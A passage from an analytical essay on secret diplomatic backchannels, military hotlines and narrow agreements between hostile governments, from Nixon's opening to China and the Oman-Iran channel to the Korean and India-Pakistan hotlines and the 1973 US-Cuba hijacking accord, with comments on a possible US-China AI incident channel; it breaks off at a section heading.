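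Nixon had meanwhile asked Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, to tell Beijing that he wanted better relations. In October 1970 Nixon told Yahya that he would send a senior envoy, and Yahya took the message to Beijing in November. Zhou addressed the question of authority in his reply, saying that Mao Zedong had approved it and that this was the first time a proposal had come "from a Head, through a Head, to a Head". Pakistan's ambassador read the reply aloud to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, who wrote it down. In January 1971 Romania delivered a similar message, so Kissinger could check one messenger against the other.

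Zhou had proposed talks about Taiwan, but Nixon wanted a wider agenda. The American answer was typed on plain paper without a letterhead or signature. By the spring of 1971 Zhou was willing to receive an envoy or even the president, although American troops were still on Taiwan. In July Kissinger pretended to fall ill during a visit to Pakistan and flew to Beijing on a Pakistani airliner. Over two days he told Zhou that the United States would withdraw most of its forces from Taiwan once the Vietnam War ended and would not support two Chinas, and they agreed that Nixon would visit. Nixon announced the visit on television four days after Kissinger left. Kissinger returned openly in October to work on the text that became the Shanghai Communiqué.

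### From Muscat to the interim nuclear deal, 2012–2013

Before it hosted any talks, Oman showed that it could get decisions out of Tehran. Iran had arrested three American hikers near the Iraqi border in 2009, and an Omani envoy, Salem al-Ismaily, helped free the last two in September 2011. In July 2012 two American officials, Jake Sullivan and Puneet Talwar, flew secretly to Muscat, the Omani capital, and met a fairly junior Iranian team. The meeting settled little, and the Americans were unsure how much the Iranians could decide.

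In March 2013 William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a larger delegation to Muscat. Burns indicated that if Iran accepted strict limits and inspections, Washington would be willing to explore a small uranium enrichment programme on Iranian soil, which it had resisted for years. Because the Americans offered only to explore the idea, they could withdraw it without breaking a promise.

Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president in June, and the new negotiators, Majid Takht-Ravanchi and Abbas Araghchi, clearly had authority. That autumn the two sides drafted much of an interim agreement in Muscat, New York and Geneva. Barack Obama told Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, about the channel at the end of September. The other five powers formally negotiating with Iran learned of it later. In November the Americans brought the draft to the formal talks in Geneva, where France's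 foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, publicly objected and won tighter terms on a reactor. Iran and the six powers agreed on the final text on 24 November. Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5% and get rid of its stock of more highly enriched material, in return for about $7 billion in sanctions relief. The press revealed the secret talks the same day. The interim deal led to the broader 2015 agreement.

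An earlier American attempt at secret talks with Iran had failed early. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration sold weapons to Iran through a middleman, Manucher Ghorbanifar, who had failed a CIA lie-detector test. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, flew to Tehran in May 1986 expecting to meet senior leaders, but none were available. A Lebanese magazine exposed the trip in November, and the scandal ended the channel.

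### Why talk that costs nothing can be believed

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that private diplomatic messages can change an adversary's mind. Many theorists have concluded that only costly acts, such as building arms or mobilising troops, can do this, because a government that was bluffing could make the same private threat. Trager begins with a case from 1876. Russia privately asked Germany what it would do if Russia fought Austria-Hungary, and Germany delicately replied that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Germany staked nothing on the answer, yet Russia afterwards expected it to support Austria, and one Russian diplomat gave this as the reason for dropping the idea of war.

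If Russia believed the reply, it might arm, look for other allies or become hostile to Germany on other matters. A government that cared little about Austria would not risk that, so Germany's willingness to give the reply was evidence that it did care.

Suppose a government is considering a private threat over something it values at *v* points. Half the time the rival gives way, and half the time it prepares for conflict and the threatening government loses 10 points. The threat gains ½*v* − 5 points on average, so it is worth making only if *v* is more than 10. A government that values the matter at 4 would lose 3 points on average, so it stays quiet, even though speaking does it no harm in itself. A rival that hears the threat can therefore infer that *v* is above 10. If the rival's reaction could not hurt the threatening government, every government would make threats and the rival would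 learn nothing from them.

In Trager's full model, a determined government may hide its intentions to catch the other side unprepared, even when stating them plainly would have made the other side give way. War can then happen even though an easily sent message would have prevented it.

The argument is convincing for governments with a relationship to protect, as Germany and Russia had. It is weaker for a pair like the United States and Iran in 2026, which have already lost most of what a threat could damage, although each could still react by arming or striking first. The argument also applies less well to reassurance. If government A's AI system damages B's networks and A says it was an accident, B learns little, because an attacker would say the same. A can make the message more believable by including the technical details B needs to stop the system, because an attacker would not want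 to share them.

### The price of offering talks in wartime

Eric Min, a political scientist, calculates in *Words of War* (2025) that about 83% of the days in wars between states passed without negotiations. One reason, he argues, is that asking for talks can look like weakness, so a failed attempt may embolden a government's enemy and anger its supporters. Fidel Castro shared this concern in February 1964, when he secretly offered to negotiate with Lyndon Johnson through Lisa Howard, an American television correspondent. He asked Johnson not to read "my desire for discussions as a sign of weakness".

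Min also separates sincere talks from insincere ones, in which at least one side wants something other than agreement. A government may negotiate to regroup, or to satisfy third parties pressing for peace, and then fight better when the talks collapse. Whether a government negotiates, and whether it does so sincerely, depends on how hard outsiders push and how much the fighting has already shown about each side's strength.

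Oriana Skylar Mastro and David Siegel's article *Talking to the Enemy* (2023), which shares its title with Berridge's book, uses a formal model in which the other side may respond to an offer of talks by escalating, hoping to force a collapse. In the model, a government will open talks if the enemy would lose more than it gained by escalating. It will also do so if it can send a signal that only a government able to withstand escalation would bother to send. The article's main case is North Vietnam, which resisted negotiations for years and agreed to them in April 1968, after its forces and their southern allies had attacked cities across South Vietnam.

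Go-betweens can reduce these problems. If Qatar writes a proposal and gives it to both sides, neither side has asked for anything, and each can reject the text without admitting interest. Keeping the first approach secret can also help. But neither go-betweens nor secrecy removes the danger that the adversary is using the talks to prepare an attack, which recent events have given Iran reason to worry about.

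### Who has carried messages in the 2026 war

Oman was again the main intermediary between Washington and Tehran in 2025 and early 2026. At the first round in Muscat, in April 2025, the delegations sat in separate rooms while Omani officials carried messages between them. Israel attacked Iran that June, days before another round was due. Talks resumed in February 2026, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February. Whatever Washington intended, an Iranian official could reasonably regard both sets of talks as insincere in Min's sense.

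Pakistan then took the lead. It shares a border with Iran and was on good terms with the Trump administration. In March it delivered a 15-point American plan, but Iran rejected it and sent back a five-point plan of its own. A two-week ceasefire followed on 8 April. Three days later the US vice-president, JD Vance, led a delegation to Islamabad for face-to-face talks, which ended without agreement. Pakistan still carried messages afterwards. Xinhua's *Pakistan submits message for Iran's supreme leader to Iranian FM* (2026) reported that in June Pakistan's interior minister brought Tehran a letter from his prime minister and army chief. On 17 June Trump, at Versailles, and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, in Tehran, signed a memorandum to end the war.

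Negotiators from the United States, Iran, Pakistan and Qatar met at the Swiss resort of Bürgenstock on 21 June. Trump threatened new strikes the same day. The National's *US-Iran talks get off to a shaky start* (2026) describes an Iranian protest, and Iran Herald's *Iranian delegation walks out of Switzerland talks over Trump's new strike threat* (2026) carried a report that the delegation had left. The talks still continued through the night. By morning the mediators had announced a high-level committee, a 60-day timetable for a final deal, and a communication line to prevent incidents in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Iran Herald's *Switzerland welcomes constructive progress made in US-Iran talks*. Fighting resumed on 8 July after attacks on commercial ships in the strait.

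Since then, several governments have carried messages to different people in Tehran. *Scoop* (Ravid, 2026), an article for the American outlet Axios, describes who talks to whom.

| Go-between | Main contacts in Tehran | Position in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Parliament speaker, foreign minister, secretary of the security council | Has given both sides a draft interim deal | Ravid, Xinhua |
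| United Arab Emirates | Commander of the Revolutionary Guards | Passes on what it hears; Washington turned down its proposals for direct talks with the Guards | Ravid |
| Pakistan | President | Has invited both sides to Islamabad again | Ravid |

Xinhua, citing the Associated Press, reports that under the Qatari draft the United States would lift its naval blockade and release some frozen assets, and Iran would let international inspectors into its bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the strait under an arrangement it has made with Oman, and nuclear talks would follow. Washington objects to the arrangement with Oman. Vance's position is that the United States will not make concessions just to get a meeting, while Iran wants the blockade and sanctions lifted first.

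Iran has also approached Britain's national security adviser, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran asked UK national security adviser to help reopen US peace talks*. An Iranian source said that Tehran needed a mediator "on the same level as America" that could put pressure on Washington. That seems a fair account of the problem. Go-betweens helped to produce a ceasefire and a memorandum in four months, and there are still plenty of them. But the two sides still disagree about the strait, and a messenger without influence over either side cannot get them to agree.

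### The case against secrecy

Secret talks leave out people who may be needed later. Nixon and Kissinger told the secretary of state, William Rogers, about the Beijing trip only just before it happened. Japan, an ally that had followed Washington in refusing to recognise Beijing, learned of Nixon's visit shortly before the television broadcast. Kissinger was in Beijing for his second visit when Taiwan lost China's seat at the United Nations in October 1971, and his presence there made American appeals on Taiwan's behalf hard to take seriously. In 2013 European governments were annoyed to discover that Washington had been negotiating without them, and the discovery gave Netanyahu another reason to campaign against the deal with Iran.

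The intermediary can also gain leverage over the government it helps. In March 1971 Pakistan's army began a campaign of mass killing in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Nixon ordered officials not to pressure Yahya. The channel to Beijing was one of his reasons for siding with Pakistan.

A government that uses several go-betweens risks sending conflicting messages. Vance met senior Qatari and Emirati officials at the White House on 3 December 2026 because, Ravid reports, he wanted both countries to tell Iran the same thing. The risk is greater when each go-between speaks to a different faction, since the Revolutionary Guards and the civilian leadership could each believe that Washington had offered something different. Go-betweens cannot fix this if the government's own messages are inconsistent, as Trump's threats during the Bürgenstock talks showed.

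The most serious objection concerns agreements that many people must accept. In January 1993 two Israeli academics began meeting officials of the Palestine Liberation Organisation (PLO) near Oslo, hosted by a Norwegian research institute. Israel did not recognise the PLO, and until that month Israeli law had banned unauthorised contact with it. Once the Palestinians had shown they could make concessions, Israel sent the head of its foreign ministry in May and then a government lawyer. The official Israeli and Palestinian delegations, who were negotiating in Washington, did not know about the Oslo talks. The two sides initialled an agreement in August, exchanged letters of recognition in September, and signed the agreement in public at the White House.

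The agreement set up Palestinian self-government in parts of the occupied territories and postponed Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders. Israel's parliament approved it by 61 votes to 50. Neither public had been prepared for it, and opponents on both sides used violence to stop it. An Israeli settler killed 29 Palestinians in Hebron in February 1994, Hamas bombed Israeli buses, and in November 1995 an Israeli extremist assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin. The following year Israelis elected Netanyahu, who had opposed the agreement. Pruitt warns that heavy reliance on backchannels can produce flimsy agreements, and Oslo was one. A few negotiators who trust one another can postpone the hardest questions without their publics having agreed to wait.

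Defenders of secrecy reply that public negotiations were already failing. The talks in Washington had gone more than a year without a breakthrough, largely because delegations that had to report every move could not make concessions. Formal nuclear negotiations with Iran had produced little for years before 2013. If news of the Muscat meetings had come out in 2012, opponents in Congress and in Tehran would probably have stopped them before there was any text to defend. Defenders add that good backchannels are secret only for a time. Nixon announced the Beijing visit within days of Kissinger's return, and the Oman channel fed into a published agreement that five other powers could amend before it was final.

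This argument is persuasive about how to begin, but it does not answer the objection about Oslo. The opening to China required little of ordinary Americans, while Oslo asked Israelis and Palestinians to change how and where they lived. A promise between two governments to warn each other of AI accidents is closer to the opening to China, since a few officials could keep it. But they could not keep it secret for long, because much of the information would come from the private companies that build and run the systems. Limits on training AI models would be harder still, because companies and legislatures would have to accept large losses under terms they had no part in drafting, and would have strong reason to undo those terms after the next election.

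## Military hotlines and incident rules

Hostile governments have set up hotlines (standing direct lines for urgent messages) between their armed forces and agreed on rules for how ships, aircraft and patrols behave when they meet. They did so because soldiers who meet on a border, or pilots who meet over a disputed sea, may have only minutes. Nixon's message to Beijing through Pakistan in the autumn of 1970 took weeks to arrive, but the delay did no harm because no fighting was imminent.

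The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 persuaded Washington and Moscow that they needed a direct line. During the crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington still sent its cables home by commercial telegraph. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) retells the ambassador's memory of hoping that the messenger carrying them would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963.

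### What a working line needs

The equipment can be crude. A pink push-button telephone at Panmunjom, the border village where officers from the two sides of the Korean War meet, connects the North Korean army with the United Nations Command, the US-led force that signed the 1953 armistice. The Washington–Moscow link was a teleprinter, so that each side could write in its own language and the other could keep the exact words and translate them without haste.

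A hotline needs someone on duty to answer it. The UN Command staffs its duty office around the clock, about 12 metres from the North Korean side, according to Asia Economy's *UN Command Maintains 24-Hour Hotline with North Korea*. Officers also need to know the other side's language and have permission to speak with its military. USO's *Korea's Uneasy Truce Keeps U.S. Troops Alert at DMZ* profiles Daniel McShane, an American naval officer who learned Korean and became one of the few Americans with authority to speak directly to the North's army.

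The North Koreans call at 9.30 a.m. and 3.30 p.m., according to Talking Points Memo, and McShane came to know them well enough to chat about love lives and the Los Angeles Dodgers. With two calls a day, a cut cable goes unnoticed for 18 hours at most. The routine also makes silence easier to interpret, because if the other side has answered every morning for a year and today does not, something has changed. On a line reserved for emergencies, an unanswered call could mean a refusal, a fault or an empty room.

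The two sides also need to agree on what the hotline is for. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident that could set off a nuclear war, and to give notice of certain missile launches. With that agreed, an officer who receives such a message knows what it is and whom to alert.

Duty officers can usually take a message but not answer it, so the reply must wait until their superiors decide. India and Pakistan shorten the wait by connecting the two generals who direct military operations and can order their troops to stop firing.

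A hotline can let one government explain a military move that another might misread. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off Egypt, and Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet officers could see American warplanes heading for the war zone, so Johnson used the Washington–Moscow hotline to explain what they were doing. The Soviet premier passed this on to Egypt. The explanation was easy to believe because the Soviets could watch where the aircraft went.

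### The pink telephone at Panmunjom

The UN Command and the North Korean army opened a hotline in 1998, according to *Hotline Between Two Koreas* (Moon and Boo, 2020). In March 2013 North Korea declared the armistice void in protest at a US–South Korean military exercise and stopped answering. The Command kept calling every day, and *Pink North Korea Direct Hotline Released by UN Command* (Yang) describes officers using megaphones to get messages across the border. North Korea started answering again in July 2018, after Kim Jong Un had met the American and South Korean presidents.

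The line has since stayed in use even when relations between North and South were very bad. In June 2020 the North blew up the office it had shared with the South, yet the UN Command passed 86 messages that year and never missed its twice-daily checks, according to Daum News' *UNC maintained communication lines with N. Korea throughout 2020*. On 9 October 2024 the North announced that it would seal its southern border. The Korea Daily's *North Korea shuts down border, severs ties with South Korea* reports that the North had told the UN Command at 9.45 that morning, to "prevent any misjudgment and accidental conflict". The North did not notify Seoul directly. In June 2025 it used the line again to say that it was resuming construction near the border.

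The calls also appear to have changed what soldiers did. In June 2026 the UN Command said that North Korean troops had adjusted their positions and moved back north after its warnings, according to Yang's *UNC and Defense Ministry in Continued Dispute*. The Command has an interest in showing that its line works.

South Korea has little control over these conversations, although its soldiers patrol the southern side. Its defence ministry regards North Korean fences 80 to 90 metres from the border as a clear violation of the armistice. The UN Command considers the fences, and mines on the North's own side, legitimate defences.

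On 21 September 2026, mines injured three South Korean soldiers. The UN Command concluded that the mines were North Korean and that the incident broke the armistice, but the North denied responsibility (Yi 2026, *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute*). The Command then contacted the North's military about holding talks on the explosions and the exact position of the border. The effort stalled after Seoul publicly demanded an apology (Kim 2026, *Seoul’s demand for mine apology derailed push for North Korea talks*).

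### The lines between the two Koreas

The two Koreas opened their first direct telephone line in September 1971 and eventually had about 50, nine of them military. Moon and Boo's best example of the lines' value is a naval battle on 29 June 2002, when a North Korean patrol boat attacked a South Korean one and 19 sailors died. The North quickly blamed local commanders in a hotline message and added, "We regret this has happened." The battle did not spread. This account comes from the memoir of Lim Dong-won, the South Korean official who had set up the line between the two intelligence services. His government was committed to reconciliation with the North, so the message probably helped it do what it already preferred.

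Moon and Boo count seven occasions between 1971 and 2020 on which North Korea cut its hotlines with the South, for about 12 years in total. Few of the disputes were about the hotlines themselves. In 2008 the North objected to South Korea's support for a UN resolution on human rights, in 2016 to the closure of a joint industrial park, and in 2020 to leaflets that defectors sent across the border. This is linkage, the suspension of one arrangement because of a dispute about another matter, and the North loses little by suspending a phone line.

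On 19 September 2018 the two defence ministers also signed rules of conduct that ended live artillery exercises near the border and kept aircraft away from it. The text at Columbia Law School bars helicopters within 10 km of the border, drones within 10 km in the west and 15 km in the east, and balloons within 25 km. It makes exceptions for work such as firefighting if the other side has notice. In encounters on land and at sea, troops must broadcast a warning, broadcast a second one, fire a warning shot, and fire another before taking military action. A soldier who hears the first shot can therefore tell that it is a warning and that there is still time to withdraw.

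The September 19 Military Agreement between North and South Korea held for about five years. On 22 November 2023, after the North launched a spy satellite, Seoul suspended the no-fly zone, and the North abandoned the whole agreement the next day. Seoul suspended the rest in June 2024. President Lee Jae Myung promised in August 2025 to restore it in stages, but by late May 2026 his government had taken no concrete steps, according to Asia Economy's *Government Reaffirms Unchanged Stance on September 19 Military Agreement Restoration*. One obstacle is that Washington had not agreed to restore the no-fly zone as of February 2026. Financial News' *U.S. has not agreed to restoring inter-Korean no-fly zone* (2026) points to American reconnaissance flights over the area.

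North Korea stopped answering South Korea's daily calls in April 2023 and has not resumed. South Korea's defence ministry said on 22 October 2026 that the two sides now rely on public statements to communicate, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea urges DPRK to return to dialogue* (2026). The next day it proposed talks on the location of the border and on restoring the military hotlines. ABC News' *South Korea proposes military talks with North Korea* (2026) reports that the North had ignored a similar offer the previous November. The South counted 50 North Korean crossings in 2026 and responded with broadcasts and warning shots. Some of the old boundary markers have disappeared, so troops on both sides may believe they are on their own ground.

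### India, Pakistan and the call of 10 May 2025

The directors general of military operations of India and Pakistan have had a hotline since the 1970s, and their staffs normally talk every week. The hotline and the two countries' yearly January exchange of lists of nuclear sites both survived the spring of 2025, when the governments expelled each other's military attachés after gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-controlled Kashmir.

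India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, and four days of missile and drone attacks followed. At 15.35 Indian time on 10 May, Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart, according to Business Today's *India, Pak agree to stop action on all fronts* (2025). They agreed to stop all firing on land, in the air and at sea from 17.00, and to speak again two days later. Neither signed anything or conceded anything about Kashmir.

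Each side accused the other of breaking the ceasefire that night, but it held. The Fiji Times' *Indian military warns Pakistan against ceasefire violations* (2025) reports that India used the same hotline on 11 May to protest and to warn that it would respond to any further violations.

How much credit the line deserves is disputed. Indian officials attributed the ceasefire to the generals' call, while Donald Trump announced that American mediation had secured it. WBUR's *India and Pakistan agree to a ceasefire in US-mediated talks* (2025) also emphasizes the American-led talks. India has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir, so it had a reason to play down the American role, and Trump had an obvious reason to play it up. Both accounts could be true, since outside pressure may have led the two governments to stop, and the generals could then use the line to set a time quickly and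 tell their forces. Without it, the two sides would have needed an intermediary to convey the decision while missiles were still being fired.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s following each other, and sometimes collided. Washington proposed talks in March 1968 and Moscow accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Naval officers negotiated in two nine-day sessions, and the encyclopaedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the speed to their practical approach. The US navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

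Under the agreement, ships must stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic, and ships following others must keep a safe distance. Crews may not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side in mock attacks. The Soviets had wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused because these could have kept them away from ships they wanted to watch. Instead, the two navies agreed to meet every year to review the past year's incidents.

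US Navy officials reported more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the year to June 1983. The Soviet fleet grew over that period, which makes the drop more impressive. But the figures come from only one side, the navy may have changed its definition of a serious incident, and captains on both sides had gained experience with each other. The agreement probably accounts for much of the drop, but its exact share is unknown.

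The agreement did not settle arguments about where ships were entitled to go. In February 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships passing through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea, where the agreement did not apply because it covers the high seas. A separate joint statement on the law dealt with that dispute in 1989. The agreement also does not prevent deliberate shows of force. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft flew low and close past the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts.

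The United States and Russia made similar rules for the air over Syria on 20 October 2015, three weeks after Russia began bombing there. Both were carrying out airstrikes in the same small airspace while backing opposite sides in the civil war. Their memorandum, which Washington kept unpublished at Russia's request, covered safe flying, radio frequencies and a telephone line on the ground. The Pentagon insisted that the agreement did not mean cooperation with Russia's campaign or approval of it, and the two sides did not share targets.

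In April 2017 American officers used the line to warn Russia before firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. Russia condemned the strike and suspended the memorandum, then resumed it within weeks. It announced another suspension that June, after an American jet shot down a Syrian one, but American officers said contact continued. Russia could keep talking privately while it protested in public because its own pilots needed the calls.

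The hotline between American and Russian forces in Syria had its hardest test in February 2018, when several hundred pro-government fighters, including Russian mercenaries, attacked a post where American troops were stationed. American officers called their Russian counterparts, who said the force was not theirs. American aircraft then killed a large number of the attackers. The call kept the two armed forces from fighting each other, but it did not protect the mercenaries, because the Russian officers had disowned them. A government could similarly disown a hacker with loose ties to it who used AI in an attack.

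### Calls that Beijing did not take

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane landed on the island without permission with its crew of 24. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but they did not take his calls, and he did not get a meeting with a Chinese diplomat until that evening. China held the crew for 11 days, until the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

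Washington and Beijing set up a hotline in 1998 and a separate military line in 2008. Ruhl cites a successful use in 2020, when American officials learned that Chinese officers feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, reportedly used the military line to assure his counterpart that none was coming.

In August 2022 Beijing openly punished the United States for a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives. Three days after she arrived, it cancelled talks between regional commanders, between defence officials and between the two navies, along with talks on climate change and drugs. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and its defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his counterpart. China's defence ministry declined, saying the American action had not created the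 right atmosphere for a conversation.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to resume military talks at a summit in November 2023. The two countries' top officers spoke that December, their navies met in April 2024, and their regional commanders talked that September. The Pentagon had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years before the summit, more than in the previous ten, and reported far fewer afterwards. The drop is weak evidence that the talks reduced intercepts, because Xi could have ordered pilots to fly more cautiously at the same time as he restored the meetings.

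Some of the silence may come from how China makes decisions, since an officer who does not yet know the leadership's position has good reason not to answer a call. That would explain the first hours in 2001, but not 15 months without scheduled talks.

### Whether safety rules invite more patrols

American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast, while China does far less near America's. Chinese officials argue for keeping such rules weak because safer patrols would lead Washington to send more. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared the rules to giving seat belts to speeding drivers. In June 2023, the day after a Chinese warship cut across the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, said the way to avoid incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away, and advised, "Mind your own business."

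The argument that safety rules can leave Beijing worse off by encouraging more American patrols is coherent. Suppose that American aircraft fly 1,000 patrols a year and one in 500 ends in a collision, which makes two collisions a year. If rules halve the risk per patrol and Washington responds by flying 20% more, there will be 1,200 patrols and 1.2 collisions. Washington, which cares about collisions, is better off. Beijing also objects to the patrols, and it gets 200 more of them in exchange for 0.8 fewer collisions. It gains only if it considers one collision more than 250 times as bad as one patrol. If only one in 10,000 patrols ended in a collision before the rules, the threshold would be 5,000. The argument is therefore stronger because collisions are already rare.

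The argument depends on the 20% figure. The United States replies that its patrols follow from intelligence needs and from rights under the law of the sea, and that it would fly them with or without rules. The South China Sea Probing Initiative, a Beijing think tank, counted about 1,000 American reconnaissance flights there in 2023, when military talks were suspended for most of the year. The patrols continued despite the suspension and the risky intercepts. Economists have had the same argument about cars since 1975, when Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers responded to compulsory safety equipment by taking more risks, which cancelled the benefit. Most later studies have found a much smaller effect.

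Austin also argued, "Dialogue is not a reward. It is a necessity." But Washington had weakened its case by imposing sanctions on Li in 2018 for buying Russian weapons. Beijing cited the sanctions as a reason for refusing a meeting between the two ministers.

Existing rules between the United States and China reflect this disagreement. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* describes them as voluntary and ambiguous, and the two sides interpret some of the main terms differently. One of the understandings calls for an annual review of incidents, as in the 1972 agreement, but Beijing has been willing to cancel the meetings.

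### Why some calls get answers

The two differences that seem to matter most are whether both sides have people in danger and whether answering reveals something a government wants to withhold.

| Line or rules | Whose forces are in danger | What answering might concede | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Command–North Korea | Both | Little; the North wants American attention | Answered, except 2013–2018 |
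| North–South Korea | Both | Treats Seoul as a partner | Unanswered since April 2023 |
| India–Pakistan | Both | Little; the generals discuss only firing | Answered during the 2025 fighting |
| US–Soviet navies | Both | Little; each followed the other | Annual reviews continued through the Cold War |
| US–Russia in Syria | Both | Little; Russia wanted equal standing | Suspended in public, mostly kept up in practice |
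| US–China | Mostly American patrols near China | Makes patrols safer | Refused in 2001, 2022 and 2023 |

Korea provides the best test because North Korea's hotlines to Seoul and to the UN Command cover the same border, weapons and danger. In October 2024 North Korea warned the UN Command but ignored Seoul, so danger alone cannot explain whom it chooses to warn. But the comparison does not show whether the North was denying Seoul status or, as some South Korean experts thought, courting Washington before an American election.

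The five-year silence at Panmunjom, from 2013 to 2018, is harder to explain this way, because the same two armies faced each other across the same line before, during and after it. What changed was the North's relations with Washington and Seoul. Test calls prevented neither that silence nor the one between the Koreas, so regular testing seems to help a line work but not to protect it from a political decision to cut it.

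The evidence is thin in other ways. There are only six cases, and judging what a government thinks it concedes by answering is partly guesswork. Knowing whether it answered can easily bias that guess. Ruhl points out that most crisis calls are secret and that nobody can know what would have happened without the hotline. Successful calls may be the least visible, since a false alarm that one conversation clears up rarely makes the news.

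On this reading, the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026 has one advantage over their military lines. An AI system that spreads through computer networks could hurt either country, so a warning would not protect only American patrols. The balloon incident is a less comfortable precedent, because China refused a call that would have asked it to explain why its balloon was in US airspace.

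## Narrow agreements on shared hazards

North Korea lost little by ignoring Seoul's calls, as did China by refusing Washington's. A government that drops an agreement on a shared hazard should lose more, because it still faces the hazard. Hostile governments have reached such agreements on hijacked airliners, nuclear sites and rivers while disputing almost everything else. Some of these agreements outlasted wars, and others ended within a few years.

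### The functionalist claim

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar, made the general case for such agreements in *A Working Peace System*, a 1943 pamphlet. He argued that governments should organise cooperation around particular needs, such as transport or health, and give each task a body with only the powers it requires. Specialists could then do the work before anyone had settled the political quarrels. He also expected cooperation to spread from one task to the next until war made little sense. Scholars call this theory functionalism. According to *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998), the people working on the United Nations Charter took these ideas into account when they planned the UN's specialised agencies.

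Critics reply that politics decides how far technical cooperation goes. Ernst Haas, in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), doubted that anyone could separate technical work from power. Miriam Lowi's *Water and Power* (1993), a study of the Jordan river basin, similarly concludes that rivals will not share a river in any serious way until they have settled their wider conflict.

### Hijackers between the United States and Cuba

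In 1961 Cuba proposed that it and the United States return anyone who hijacked a plane or boat from one country to the other. Washington refused because it regarded Cubans who escaped this way as refugees. By the end of the decade most hijackings were from the United States to Cuba. Hijackers targeted 40 American airliners in 1969, and Washington offered Cuba much the same deal it had turned down. Cuba insisted on equal treatment, which meant the United States would also have to return or try Cuban hijackers.

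In November 1972 three fugitives seized a Southern Airways plane, wounded the co-pilot and threatened to crash into a nuclear site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The hijacking ended in Havana, where Cuba arrested them and returned the ransom. The United States and Cuba then negotiated through the Swiss embassy and reached an agreement on hijacking three months later.

The United States and Cuba made their hijacking agreement by exchanging notes through third countries, without signing a joint document. On 15 February 1973 the US secretary of state, William Rogers, wrote to the Czechoslovak embassy, which represented Cuba in Washington, and Cuba's foreign minister wrote to the Swiss ambassador in Havana. The notes appear in the United Nations' *Exchange of notes constituting an agreement relating to hijacking of aircraft* (1974). Each government had to return hijackers or try them for the offence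 with the heaviest penalty, and send back the passengers, the aircraft and any ransom. It could show leniency only to people who had fled imminent death for political reasons and had hurt nobody. Each also had to punish anyone on its territory who prepared attacks on the other's ships or aircraft, which mattered to Cuba because exiles in Florida were raiding its boats. The agreement had a five-year term, and either side could end it with six months' notice. It did not provide for regular exchange of information, and its duties arose only when someone committed an offence.

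Rogers told the Swiss ambassador that a hijacking agreement would not change American policy towards Cuba, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation between Secretary Rogers and Swiss Ambassador Schnyder*. Richard Nixon was also anxious that nobody see the agreement as a step towards normal relations.

Hijackings fell sharply. A press report, *Hijacker gives himself up to Castro*, describes a June 1979 case as the first hijacking of an American airliner to Cuba since 1974. The memorandum probably explains only part of the decline, because American airports had begun searching all passengers in January 1973.

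In April 1976 gunmen killed a Cuban fisherman in the Straits of Florida, and Cuban exiles in Miami claimed responsibility. Fidel Castro threatened to end the U.S.-Cuba agreement on hijacking unless the attacks stopped, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Threat to U.S.-Cuba agreement*. On 6 October a bomb destroyed a Cuban airliner off Barbados, killing all 73 people on board. Nine days later Castro blamed the CIA and gave notice that Cuba would end the agreement. Washington denied any involvement and called Cuba's action "unjustified and arbitrary" in the State Department's *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Embassy in Havana*.

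This was not purely a case of linkage, because the memorandum covered attacks on Cuban boats and aircraft, and Castro complained that Washington was not restraining the people behind them.

The Carter administration let the agreement expire in April 1977, although relations were improving by then. Luers, in *Briefing Memorandum From the Acting Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs*, told the new secretary of state that Cuba had just offered talks on fishing, its first such initiative since 1961, and the administration considered discussing hijacking too.

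After leaving the agreement, Cuba could still cooperate when it chose, because it had its own reasons to discourage hijackers. After a series of hijackings in 1980, it announced that it might send offenders back, the Christian Science Monitor's *Cuba slams door on refugee-skyjackers* (1980) reported. Within hours, two men threatened a flight attendant with petrol and forced another airliner to Havana. Cuba returned them, and an American judge sentenced them to 40 years, according to the Los Angeles Times.

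### India and Pakistan's nuclear lists

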